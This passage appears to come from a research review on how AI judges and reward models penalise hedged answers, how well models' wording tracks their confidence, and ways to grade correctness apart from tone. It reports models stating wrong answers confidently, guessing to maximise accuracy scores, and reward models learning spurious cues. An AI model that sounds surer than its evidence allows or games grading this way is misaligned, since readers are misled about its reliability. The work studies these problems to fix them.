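The warning and self-correction each removed about half of the errors that gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 made. For gpt-oss-120b, the warning reduced errors from 38 in 500 to 20. Claude made only five errors without either method, so we can conclude little from its results. The warning seems the better choice, since it worked about as well as self-correction and needs no extra model calls.

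Self-correction also had a weakness in the authority test. Claude made 106 errors there, of which the warning fixed 62 and self-correction only 28. When Claude reviewed its choice of the Wakefield answer, it recognised that the paper was fraudulent but decided that it had not been biased, because it had picked the answer for its relevance. A judge can apparently recognise the problem with an answer and still justify having chosen it. Claude's reason wasn't absurd, since the question asked what link Wakefield's paper had "confirmed".

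The confidence test always made the wrong answer the assertive one, so a judge that picked the less certain answer every time would score close to 100%. The warning included the sentence "Overconfidence can mask falsehoods", which might push a judge toward doing this. Some of the improvement could therefore come from a new bias against confident answers rather than better detection of errors.

Something like this may have happened when Zhou, Huang and colleagues trained judges to resist bias. For the training data, they had a generator write misleading features, such as assertive wording, into only the worse responses. Before training, Qwen2.5 7B was right on 71.8% of JudgeBiasBench's original pairs and 61.4% of the altered ones. Afterwards, it was right on 72.1% of the originals and 77.4% of the altered pairs. A judge that ignored the misleading alterations should have done about equally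 well on both, so the higher score on altered pairs suggests that it had learned to treat the added features as signs of a bad answer. These figures combine all 12 biases, so they don't show how much of this applies to assertiveness.

An AI judge that penalizes a confident tone would mark down some right answers for sounding sure, which is no better than marking them down for hedging. A fair test of any warning to judges about confident tone would need as many pairs in which the right answer is the confident one as pairs in which it is the hedged one.

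## What an assistant's wording tells its readers

Hedges are useful only if the assistant uses them more when it is less sure, and if readers respond by checking the answer or trusting it less. Training that penalises hedging could weaken the relationship between the assistant's hedging and its uncertainty. Hedges also fail to help if readers ignore them or reject a correct answer because it was hedged.

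### Assertiveness and certainty in GPT-4

In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) tested the first link by having GPT-4 judge political statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. GPT-4 explained each verdict and gave an uncertainty score, which the researchers rescaled to match how often such verdicts were right. To measure how assertive the explanations sounded, they collected human assertiveness ratings of 800 other texts and trained GPT-4o to predict those ratings.

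They then asked 467 people in the United States to rate the assertiveness of four explanations each, from 0 to 10. GPT-4o's assertiveness ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with people's, but only 0.064 with GPT-4's certainty. Taken at face value, the second figure means that the assertiveness of GPT-4's wording was almost unrelated to its certainty.

The correlation of 0.064 probably understates the link between tone and GPT-4's certainty. The survey included both GPT-4's original explanations and versions that GPT-4o had rewritten to sound more or less assertive. Rewriting changes the tone but not GPT-4's certainty, so pooling the versions weakens the correlation. For the originals alone, it was 0.154. The reported p-value implies only about 80 texts, so the true correlation could be anywhere from just below zero to about 0.36. An earlier comparison without the rewritten versions gave a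 rank correlation of 0.3.

It is also unclear what the certainty score measures, because Ghafouri and colleagues describe it in one place as GPT-4's confidence in its verdict and in another as the probability that the statement is true. Under the second definition, a score of 3% means GPT-4 is almost sure the statement is false. A model whose tone matched its certainty perfectly would then sound assertive at both ends of the scale and hesitant in the middle, which could give a correlation of zero. If the correlations used this version of the score, they are poor evidence of whether the wording matched GPT-4's certainty.

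### Strong wording and wrong answers

A simpler test is whether an assistant makes fewer mistakes when it sounds sure. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) ran this test in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages and prompted them to include a phrase showing how confident they were. People rated how certain GPT-4o's wording sounded, and classifiers trained on those ratings rated the Llama models' wording.

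The table compares the share of all answers that were wrong with the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong, for the four languages that the researchers later tested on readers:

| Language | GPT-4o, all / strong | Llama 3.1 70B, all / strong | Llama 3.1 8B, all / strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 19% / 11% | 33% / 36% | 41% / 38% |
| French | 24% / 16% | 42% / 43% | 63% / 63% |
| German | 22% / 15% | 66% / 66% | 77% / 77% |
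| Japanese | 23% / 15% | 54% / 53% | 69% / 70% |

GPT-4o's error rate was about a third lower when it used strong wording. The Llama models were wrong about as often with strong wording as without it, so their wording didn't help readers judge whether an answer was correct. Rathi and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is worse outside English, but for Llama this is mostly because the models were less accurate in the other languages. The prompts may also have led models to choose expressions of certainty or uncertainty arbitrarily, because each prompt contained ten example answers with such expressions in random order.

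### Which hedges mean what

Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They allowed for the possibility that a model uses words differently from people. If one model always used "perhaps" to mean 80% confidence, its regular users could learn that.

They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how many of the new answers did not contradict it. If 8 of 10 did not, the confidence was 0.8. For each marker, they averaged the confidence of all the sentences that contained it, and checked how well this average predicted confidence in new sentences with the same marker. These are the results for five of the models:

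| Model | Average miss, same test | Average miss, different test | Spread between markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

A reader who had learned what GPT-5's markers meant on one set of questions would misjudge its confidence by 26 points on another. The last column is the standard deviation of the markers' average confidences divided by their mean. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's markers averaged 80% confidence, a spread of 0.08 would put most of them between about 74% and 86%. Its small errors are less impressive than they look, because they are easy to achieve when every marker means nearly the same thing.

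Most models' markers ranked in a similar order from one test to another, but the ranking counted a plain sentence as a marker. Without plain sentences, the average rank correlation between tests fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B. Readers can therefore probably learn more from whether these models hedge than from which hedge they use.

Liu and Cohan told the models to use markers when uncertain, so their results don't show how often the models hedge unprompted. Repeated answers are also an imperfect measure of knowledge, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time and so appear fully confident.

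Overconfidence also varies with task difficulty. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, reports that current commercial models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Readers therefore can't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every confidence score, because that would make scores on the easiest tasks even less accurate.

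### What readers miss

Even when a model has useful information about its own reliability, its ordinary wording may not convey it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured this loss of information. In the first experiment, 122 people read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The study compared these estimates with the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, which participants could not see.

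This table gives the AUC for each, where 0.5 means no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones:

| Model | Model's own probabilities | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers also overestimated how often GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 were right on multiple-choice questions. The researchers picked questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, which left the models with accuracies of only 55% and 50%. This may explain some of the overestimation, because participants who expected the models to do as well as usual would have guessed too high. The low accuracy doesn't so easily explain why readers had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

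In the second experiment, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths that began with wording such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence rose at each step. It also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC on that task was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for replies that gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. A long explanation can therefore make an answer more convincing even without wording that expresses certainty.

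Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's probabilities by keeping only the ratings where the two already matched, such as ratings of "I am not sure" explanations for low-probability answers. In these cases, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is a simulation, since no participant used an assistant that consistently worded its answers this way. People who used one might learn that its hedges were reliable and do better still.

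However, matching the wording did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most lacked the expertise to find a better answer, so knowing that the model's answer was doubtful was of limited use to them. When they chose a different answer from the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

### When readers can check

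In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the internet. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of them wrong. For two of these groups, half of the answers contained a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so they did not indicate which answers were wrong.

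| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly | Willing to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy compared with no hedges. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so it would be premature to conclude that assistants should hedge in the first person. Within each group, agreement was lower for hedged answers than for unhedged ones, and the drop was larger with impersonal hedges (from 84.7% to 70.9%) than with first-person ones (from 79.5% to 73.4%).

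The hedge also replaced the "Yes" or "No" at the start of the answer, so some of the drop in agreement may have come from the answer being less direct rather than from the doubt it expressed.

The obvious risk of hedging is that people reject right answers. Since the AI was right exactly half the time, we can estimate how often this happened:

agreement with right answers = overall agreement + accuracy − 50%

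agreement with wrong answers = overall agreement − accuracy + 50%

People agreed with about 95% of right answers and 67% of wrong ones when the answers had no hedges, and with about 98% and 52% when they had first-person hedges. These figures are rough because they are calculated from published percentages that are estimates from a statistical model rather than raw counts. Still, they suggest that hedges led people to reject more errors without rejecting more right answers.

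Random hedges could help here because they encouraged checking. Participants were less likely to say they had relied on the AI for hedged answers, and those in the first-person group searched the internet more often. Checking usually confirms a right answer, so the main drawback was the extra time. Participants spent about 23 seconds longer on answers with an impersonal hedge than on unhedged answers in the same group.

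Hedging could easily do more harm in other settings. Suppose hedges lead readers to ignore 15% of all the assistant's answers and rely on their own research instead, which is right 74% of the time. This raises readers' accuracy from 50% to about 54% if the assistant is right half the time, but lowers it from 95% to about 92% if the assistant is right 95% of the time. Kim and colleagues used an unusually unreliable assistant, so doubting it helped readers more than it normally would.

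If an assistant hedges every answer, readers can't use the hedges to decide what to check, and they may reasonably start to ignore them.

### Hedges in other languages

Something like this may already happen in languages where hedging is routine. When Rathi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to use markers in Japanese, 59% of the markers were weakeners, while in English most were moderate or strong. The researchers then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, and had them answer geography questions in that language and in English. Participants saw only the start of a reply and decided whether to rely on it, as in the trivia game that Zhou and colleagues ran with people in the United States.

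Participants relied on hedged replies more often in Japanese than in English, while French and German hedges had about the same effect as English ones. Rathi and colleagues take this to mean that Japanese readers discount hedges. But participants also relied more on moderate and strong wording in Japanese, so they may have been more willing to rely on Japanese replies however they were worded.

The researchers estimated the risk to readers by multiplying how often people relied on strong wording by how often strongly worded answers were wrong. For GPT-4o, this gives 66% × 11%, or about 7%, in English and 79% × 15%, or about 12%, in Japanese. These figures apply only to strongly worded answers. Comparing the total risk would also require counting how often the assistant uses strong wording and how often people rely on its hedged and plain answers when those answers are wrong.

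### The argument of "The Polite Liar"

In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from bullshit. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter cares only about making an impression. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that RLHF produces the second kind of speech:

1. Raters prefer answers that are fluent, complete and helpful, and they mark down admissions of doubt.
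2. A reward model learns these preferences, which concern how an answer comes across and not whether it is true.
3. Training then teaches the assistant to sound as if it knows, whether or not it has any evidence.
4. The assistant's assertions therefore depend on the impression they make, which is Frankfurt's mark of bullshit.

The argument is about what training rewards, so it doesn't require the assistant to have beliefs or intentions, such as an intent to deceive.

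DeVilling also explains why good calibration is not enough for honesty. Suppose a model assigns 70% confidence to each of 50 answers and gets 35 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but if every reply reads "The answer is X", readers see the same certainty each time and will be misled by the 15 wrong ones. Results from Steyvers and colleagues support this, since the models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than readers could.

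The second step, DeVilling's claim that none of the preferences behind RLHF encode truth, is too strong. OpenAI asked for truthful answers in its instructions to the InstructGPT raters, and raters do notice some errors. In the tests by Fein and colleagues, recent reward models also preferred plain right answers to plain wrong ones about three quarters of the time in most cases. If truth had no effect on the reward, they would have done so only half the time. It is more defensible to say that training neither rewards nor penalizes truth where raters can't check it. That still covers many of the questions on which people most need an honest answer.

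DeVilling proposes rewarding assistants for sounding only as sure as their evidence allows. The measure, Φ, divides how confident an answer sounds by how well evidence supports it, so a value near 1 is ideal. DeVilling presents it as a guide rather than a working metric because nobody has a reliable scale for evidence. A ratio also seems the wrong choice. If both quantities ran from 0 to 1, an answer with confidence 0.02 and support 0.01 would have the same Φ as one with confidence 0.9 and support 0.45, although only the second is likely to mislead anyone.

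### What OpenAI asks for

DeVilling describes honesty in current alignment practice as little more than not overtly lying. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec sets a stricter standard, ranking right answers higher when they are stated plainly and wrong answers higher when they are hedged.

However, a rule can ask for behaviour that isn't rewarded. To measure compliance, researchers would need to record how often an assistant hedges right and wrong answers when nobody has asked it to hedge. Liu and Cohan's results for GPT-5 are relevant but don't measure this, because their prompts asked for markers and they compared the markers with the consistency of GPT-5's answers. Rathi and colleagues found that 11% of GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers were wrong, but this finding has the same limitation, and they collected the answers before OpenAI published this version of the rules.

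### Whether raters are to blame

Raters' dislike of hedging could explain why assistants are overconfident, but so could several other parts of training. Rathi and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion that models learn overconfidence from online forums, where people asking questions often sound certain and those answering them hedge. A model trained on such text might associate certainty with not knowing the answer.

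Example answers used for fine-tuning may also contribute to a confident tone. Their writers usually know the answer or can look it up, so they have little reason to hedge. A model trained to imitate these answers may learn not to hedge even when it can't answer reliably. Grading by accuracy alone could have a similar effect, because it gives no credit for admitting doubt.

These explanations make different predictions about when overconfidence should appear:

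| Suspected cause | What we should see |
|---|---|
| Text used in pretraining | Overconfidence before any fine-tuning |
| Example answers | An increase after supervised fine-tuning |
| Raters' preferences | An increase after preference training, and a smaller one if the preference data does not penalise hedging |
| Accuracy-only grading | An increase after training against answer keys, even without raters |

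The existing evidence supports more than one cause. In the GPT-3 family, only the model trained with RLHF used more strengtheners than weakeners, which points to preference training. But Yaldiz and colleagues found extreme overconfidence in models trained with verifiable rewards, which raters' preferences can't explain. DeVilling's example of an assistant that invents the current time in Tokyo doesn't distinguish between the causes. A model trained only to predict text might also supply a time, because that is how such questions usually continue.

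Liu and Cohan tested only models trained with RLHF, so their results can't show whether RLHF made hedges less informative. A direct test would be to train several copies of the same model, changing only how raters score hedging in the preference data. If raters are an important cause of less informative hedges, copies trained on data without a penalty for hedging should hedge more of their wrong answers and about the same share of their right ones.

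## Grading substance with confidence markers held fixed

To score correctness alone, developers have to keep an answer's wording from affecting the score. Of the methods already discussed, PPO-C removes a stated confidence score before the reward model rates the answer, Fein and colleagues subtract a hedging direction from a reward model's internal state, and developers can instruct an AI judge to ignore tone. Developers can also rewrite the answers, grade their claims separately, train the scorer on ties, or adjust the results statistically.

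An invented judge helps to compare these methods. It scores the four answers about the capital of Mauritania as follows:

| | Plain | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 8 | 5.5 |
| Wrong | 6 | 3.5 |

Being right is worth 2 points and a hedge costs 2.5, so all four scores fit the formula

score = 6 + 2 × right − 2.5 × hedged

where "right" and "hedged" are each 1 or 0. The judge prefers the right answer whenever both answers have the same wording, but "It's Nouadhibou" beats "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott" by 6 to 5.5. Strong judges seldom make this mistake on well-known questions, as Yin and colleagues found, but three of Fein and colleagues' five reward models did worse than chance on a similar comparison.

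If each method worked perfectly, the scores would be:

| Method | Right, plain | Right, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Neutral rewriting | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Claim-level grading | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Training on ties | 6.75 | 6.75 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Statistical adjustment | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

A method that removes only part of the hedging penalty can still put the right answer first. The right hedged answer is half a point behind the wrong confident one, so removing just over a fifth of the penalty puts it ahead. If being right were worth only 0.5 points, the method would have to remove more than four fifths of the penalty.

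### Rewriting every answer in one neutral style

In neutral rewriting, a language model rewrites each answer in a fixed style before the judge sees it. The model is instructed to keep every claim and leave out expressions of certainty or doubt. Both right answers become "It's Nouakchott" and both wrong ones become "It's Nouadhibou", so the judge gives the right answers 8 and the wrong ones 6.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a study of language bias in AI judges, uses a stricter version to build its test pairs. A model first answers the question without seeing the candidate answers, to produce a natural phrasing. A second prompt then puts both candidates into that phrasing, so the two responses differ only in the substance of the answer. This suits short answers, but two long answers usually differ in too many places to share one template.

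*Beyond the Surface* (2025) provides the closest measurement of the effect of a shared style, though it measures self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. DeepSeek-V3 rewrote two models' answers in the same "attractive" or "humorous" style. The attractive style reduced measured self-preference from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3% to 1.4% for the 70B version. The humorous style reduced it from 8.4% to 5.9% for Qwen2.5 7B. These are reductions of roughly 30% to 60%, but they don't directly measure the effect of hedging, and neither style is neutral.

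A rewriter also makes changes it wasn't asked to make. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o corrected typos whatever the instruction. To demonstrate the problem, they used film reviews to test whether starting with a vowel affects a reward model's score, which it shouldn't. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these had a reward of −7.6, which rose to −5.6 when GPT-4o rewrote the review to start with a consonant. Comparing the two suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points, but GPT-4o had also fixed the typos.

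Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time, back to its original form, and compare the two rewrites. The second rewrite started with a vowel again but had no typos, and its reward was also −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero. In general:

effect of an attribute = average of [reward of the rewrite with the attribute − reward of the rewrite without it]

Neither term uses the original text, so any tidying that happens in both directions cancels out. Tidying can also distort neutral rewriting. If a developer rewrites only the hedged answers, those answers end up tidier than the plain ones, and the judge may score them higher for it. Every answer should therefore go through the rewriter, including those that are already plain.

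RATE measures how much an attribute affects a reward model's scores on average and doesn't grade individual answers. Reber and colleagues applied it to length, complexity, helpfulness and sentiment, but not to confidence. They found that much of the apparent advantage of long answers came from other differences between long and short ones. A developer could measure a hedging penalty in the same way, but the method assumes that the rewriter makes the same unintended changes whether it adds or removes the attribute. That may not hold for hedges, because the rewriter may strengthen a claim when it removes doubt and make the answer vaguer when it adds doubt.

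### Grading claims one at a time

Claim-level grading splits an answer into short statements that make sense on their own, checks each against a reference or a search result, and reports the share that are true. "I'm not sure, but I think the capital is Nouakchott, which is on the Atlantic coast" becomes two claims, one about the capital and one about the coast. Neither claim includes "I'm not sure" or "I think", so the hedging should not affect the score.

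Grading substance with confidence markers held fixed can find errors that a grade for the final answer misses. In an example from *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model correctly identifies Te as the symbol for tellurium, but adds that Franz Müller discovered the element in copper ore from the Ural Mountains, when he actually found it in gold ore from Transylvania. The paper presents this as a correct answer that needed no sign of uncertainty, which is reasonable if only the final answer counts.

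However, the share of true claims can be a poor measure of whether a response answers the question correctly. Nouadhibou is also on the Atlantic coast, so a response that wrongly calls it the capital of Mauritania and mentions the coast scores 50%. With eight more true facts about the city, it would score 90%. If a question has only one answer, the claim that gives it should be graded separately.

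The method also depends on how the extractor handles hedges. If it outputs "The speaker thinks the capital is Nouakchott", the checker has to assess a claim about the speaker instead of the capital. If it treats "maybe it's Nouakchott" as asserting nothing, a correct but hedged answer contains no claims and can't earn credit. "It's either Nouakchott or Nouadhibou" is a single true claim, but an extractor that splits it would produce one true claim and one false one.

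Giving the judge a reference answer isn't enough to prevent these problems. In the EMBER tests by Lee and colleagues, GPT-4o accepted fewer correct answers when they were hedged, even with the reference in its prompt. The judges were given whole answers, so this is only indirect evidence about claim-level grading, but it suggests that hedges must be removed before the claim reaches the checker. Running a claim-level grader on EMBER's plain and hedged versions of the same answers would show whether claim-level grading removes the penalty for hedging.

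### Training on ties

A reward model can learn to ignore a difference if its training data label the two answers as equally good. For a tie between answers A and B, with Δ = r(A) − r(B), the loss is

loss = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two rewards are equal. If we treat the invented judge's scores as rewards, the 2.5-point gap between the plain and hedged right answers gives a loss of 1.33. Training pulls the two scores together. If both scores in each pair move by the same amount, the right answers meet at 6.75 and the wrong answers at 4.75. Training still needs ordinary preference pairs to keep the right answers ahead of the wrong ones, because a model that gave every answer the same score would minimize the loss on every tie.

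The data may still contain the raters' original preferences, in which case the ties shrink the gap without closing it. Suppose the plain version wins 92% of the time in the matched pairs already in the data, a gap of 2.5. If the developer adds an equal number of matched pairs labeled as ties, the best-fitting win rate is about 71%, a gap of 0.9. With nine times as many ties as preferences, the gap falls to about 0.2.

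*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses this loss in a method called Crome. A language model names the attributes that make an answer good, such as factuality and relevance, then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time. These pairs train the reward model to score those attributes, and the tie pairs train it to ignore attributes that shouldn't matter. Crome makes tie pairs by attaching two answers to an unrelated question, so they aren't matched pairs in the sense used here. For example, two answers about Mauritania tie when the question is how to make sloe gin, because neither is useful, however confident it sounds.

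This approach doesn't require anyone to list the biases in advance. But, at least for hedging, the reward model may learn to give all irrelevant answers the same low score and still penalise hedges in relevant ones.

With Gemma 2 9B as the starting model, Crome picked the better answer on RewardBench 87.8% of the time, compared with 82.5% for an earlier data-augmentation method and 81.2% for ordinary training. Srivastava and colleagues also tested it on 23 changes that should not affect an answer's quality, including paraphrasing, stray punctuation and irrelevant text or code, and Crome did best on 21. Its accuracy still fell by 19.8% from the standard benchmark to the altered one, only slightly less than the earlier method's 21.5%, so much of its lead on altered text came from being more accurate to begin with. Every version of Crome with tie pairs did better than one without them, which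 is good evidence that the ties help.

None of these main results isolates the effect of confidence markers. Crome could even make a hedging penalty worse. If the language model lists "directness" as an attribute of good answers, it may add hedges to create the less direct version, and the reward model would then learn to score hedged answers lower.

Srivastava and colleagues also tried labeling an answer and its paraphrase as a tie, which is closer to training on matched pairs. They warn that a paraphrase can accidentally change the content, which may make the label wrong. Adding a short, fixed hedge before an otherwise identical answer is less risky, although a reward model trained on one phrase may not learn to ignore others.

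A training set could include a right and a wrong answer to each question, each in a plain and a hedged version. Plain and hedged versions of the same answer would count as ties, and right answers would beat wrong ones whatever the wording of either. The combinations of correctness and wording need to be balanced. When Zhou, Huang and colleagues put misleading features only in the worse answers, their reward models seemed to overcorrect in the same way as their AI judge. The model based on Llama 3.1 8B was right on 77.2% of the original test pairs and 83.7% of the altered ones.

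Training can also unintentionally change how a reward model responds to hedges. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained a reward model on pairs in which the chosen answer was the politer one. The chosen answers also contained 37% more hedges than the rejected ones. Training raised the correlation between the model's preferences and the difference in hedging from 0.07 to 0.26. The chosen answers were also longer, so hedging may not be the only cause, but matching the answers in each pair would have avoided this uncertainty.

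### Adjusting the statistics

The last method leaves both the answers and the scorer alone. The developer collects many comparisons, measures how assertive each answer sounds, and adds a term for it to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(quality of A − quality of B + γ × (assertiveness of A − assertiveness of B))

"Quality" is usually a single number for the model that wrote the answer, and γ is the estimated effect of sounding assertive. Setting the difference in assertiveness to zero gives the predicted result for two equally assertive answers. For the invented judge, the same approach recovers the 2.5-point penalty for hedging, and scoring every answer as if it had no hedge gives 8 for right answers and 6 for wrong ones.

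Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, publishes a leaderboard with this kind of adjustment, called style control. According to *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), it covers answer length and formatting. The paper applies a similar adjustment to an AI judge's choices, with terms for the number of tokens and the density of headers, bold text and lists, but none for confidence. The judge's adjusted ranking had 98.6% agreement with the adjusted human ranking. This can't show that the adjustment removed every effect of style, because the rankings would still agree if people and the judge both favoured confident wording.

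Adding a term for assertiveness requires a way to measure it. Hosking and colleagues asked people to rate it, and also tried an automated substitute, a program that classifies the sentiment of Twitter posts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses an even simpler method, a word list. It counts hedges such as "might", "perhaps" and "unclear", and boosters such as "definitely" and "obviously", skipping any that follow a negation within three words. The list was made for explanations of moral judgments, and would miss the hedge in "I'm not sure, but it's Nouakchott". *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) notes that hedge detection depends heavily on the type of text.

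Hedged answers may really be worse, a harder problem that a good measure of assertiveness would not solve. Suppose a judge ignores hedges completely and gives every right answer 8 and every wrong one 6. If 80% of plain answers and 30% of hedged answers are right, the averages are 7.6 and 6.6. A statistical model that doesn't include correctness would attribute the 1-point difference to hedging and add a point to every hedged answer. A correct hedged answer would then score 9, while the same answer stated plainly would score 8. Adding a term for the overall quality of each model being graded doesn't prevent this, because the same model can hedge mostly on the questions it gets wrong.

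The error can also go the other way. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, the cautious texts seemed to contain fewer factual errors than the assertive ones, so an adjustment that assumed the opposite would be wrong for those texts. Including correctness in the statistical model would help, but a developer who knew which answers were right could just count them. It makes more sense to estimate γ from matched pairs, where correctness can't differ, and apply it to the rest of the data.

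### Words that belong to the claim

All four methods need to separate how sure the speaker is from what the speaker is claiming. Deleting "I'm not sure, but" from "I'm not sure, but it's Nouakchott" leaves the claim unchanged, because the phrase only describes the speaker's confidence. In "Ibuprofen may cause stomach ulcers", however, "may" is part of the claim. Without it, the sentence would mean that ibuprofen normally causes ulcers, which is false for most people who take it.

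Linguists have long distinguished these uses of hedging words. *Navigating the Grey Area* separates words that weaken a speaker's commitment to a statement from words that mark something as a loose fit for a category, such as "sort of" in "a tomato is sort of a vegetable". One test is whether a fully informed speaker would still use the word. A pharmacologist who knew everything about ibuprofen would still say it may cause ulcers, but someone who knew the capital of Mauritania would not say "maybe it's Nouakchott".

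Some sentences don't clearly pass or fail this test. "The fire may have been arson" could express the speaker's own doubt or accurately report that investigators haven't found the cause. "Historians disagree about the date" sounds uncertain, but it is a claim about historians and can be checked.

Automatic tools often don't make this distinction. Liu and Cohan extracted hedges from models' answers using a prompt whose examples group "might" and "is a possibility" with "I think". That is reasonable for answers like "Emmett is a possibility", where the phrase can only express doubt. The word list for moral judgments also includes "may", "might" and "could". Either tool would flag the "may" or "might" in an accurate medical warning.

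Removing a hedge can make a true answer false. Suppose the invented judge treats "Ibuprofen may cause stomach ulcers" as a right answer with a hedge and gives it 5.5. If a careless rewriter removes "may", the answer becomes false, and the judge scores it as a wrong plain answer. It gets 6, which is half a point more than the hedged version got but less than the 8 that the original deserved.

The same confusion causes a different error in each of the other methods. An extractor that drops "may" gives the checker a false claim. Labeling "may cause" and "causes" as a tie trains a reward model to ignore a difference that should affect its score. A statistical adjustment would give careful medical answers extra credit for doubts they never expressed.

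When test designers add hedges, they may also change the content. Yin and colleagues had a language model insert wording such as "It is possible that", then checked 50 examples by hand and judged that the content had not changed. But read literally, "It is possible that the capital is Nouakchott" is a weaker claim than "The capital is Nouakchott".

It is probably safest to remove only phrases that clearly describe the speaker, such as "I'm not sure, but" and "I think", and to leave doubtful cases alone. Tone will still have some effect, but even a partial correction can put a right answer ahead of a wrong one. A rewriter that deletes too much can make a right answer wrong.

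### No reason to hedge a wrong answer

Even a perfect correction for confidence has a drawback if developers use the scores for training. The invented judge would give 6 to both "It's Nouadhibou" and "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouadhibou", although the second is less likely to mislead anyone. The scores therefore wouldn't reward an assistant for admitting that it doesn't know the capital.

This is still an improvement on the original judge, which took off 2.5 points for every hedge. Under the formula for the best policy, a reward gap of zero leaves the odds of hedging unchanged. Training would stop removing hedges, but it wouldn't move them from right answers to wrong ones, so an assistant that hedged at random before training would still do so afterward.

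*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* shows what a correctness score leaves out. The model in that paper can write a marker in its reasoning when it is uncertain, which gives four outcomes:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right | No need to intervene | False alarm |
| Wrong | Silent failure | Useful warning |

A score that ignores confidence markers is the same for both outcomes in each row, so it doesn't distinguish a silent failure from a useful warning. An assistant in training needs some reward for hedging in the right places, so a developer who strips the markers before grading should also keep the original answers.

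## Rewarding confidence that matches accuracy

A developer who knows which answers are right can reward confidence on right answers and doubt on wrong ones, so that an assistant scores highest when it sounds as sure as its accuracy warrants. In the simplest version, the assistant either answers or says "I don't know", and the scoring favours "I don't know" when the assistant is unsure enough.

### Why guessing wins

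Most tests give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A guess with a 60% chance of being right is then worth 0.6 points on average, and even a guess with a 1% chance is worth more than not answering. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students who bluff in exams. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

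Kalai and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text will invent some facts, such as birthdays. The share it gets wrong should be at least about as large as the share that appear exactly once in its training data, so if 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. Models rarely get capital cities wrong because those appear so often. Later training can teach a model to answer "I don't know", but a developer who compares models by accuracy will tend to pick the one that guesses.

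The remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. If t is the confidence above which a model should answer, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" still scores 0. A guess with probability p of being right then has

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For a guess with a 60% chance:

| t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score of the guess |
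|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

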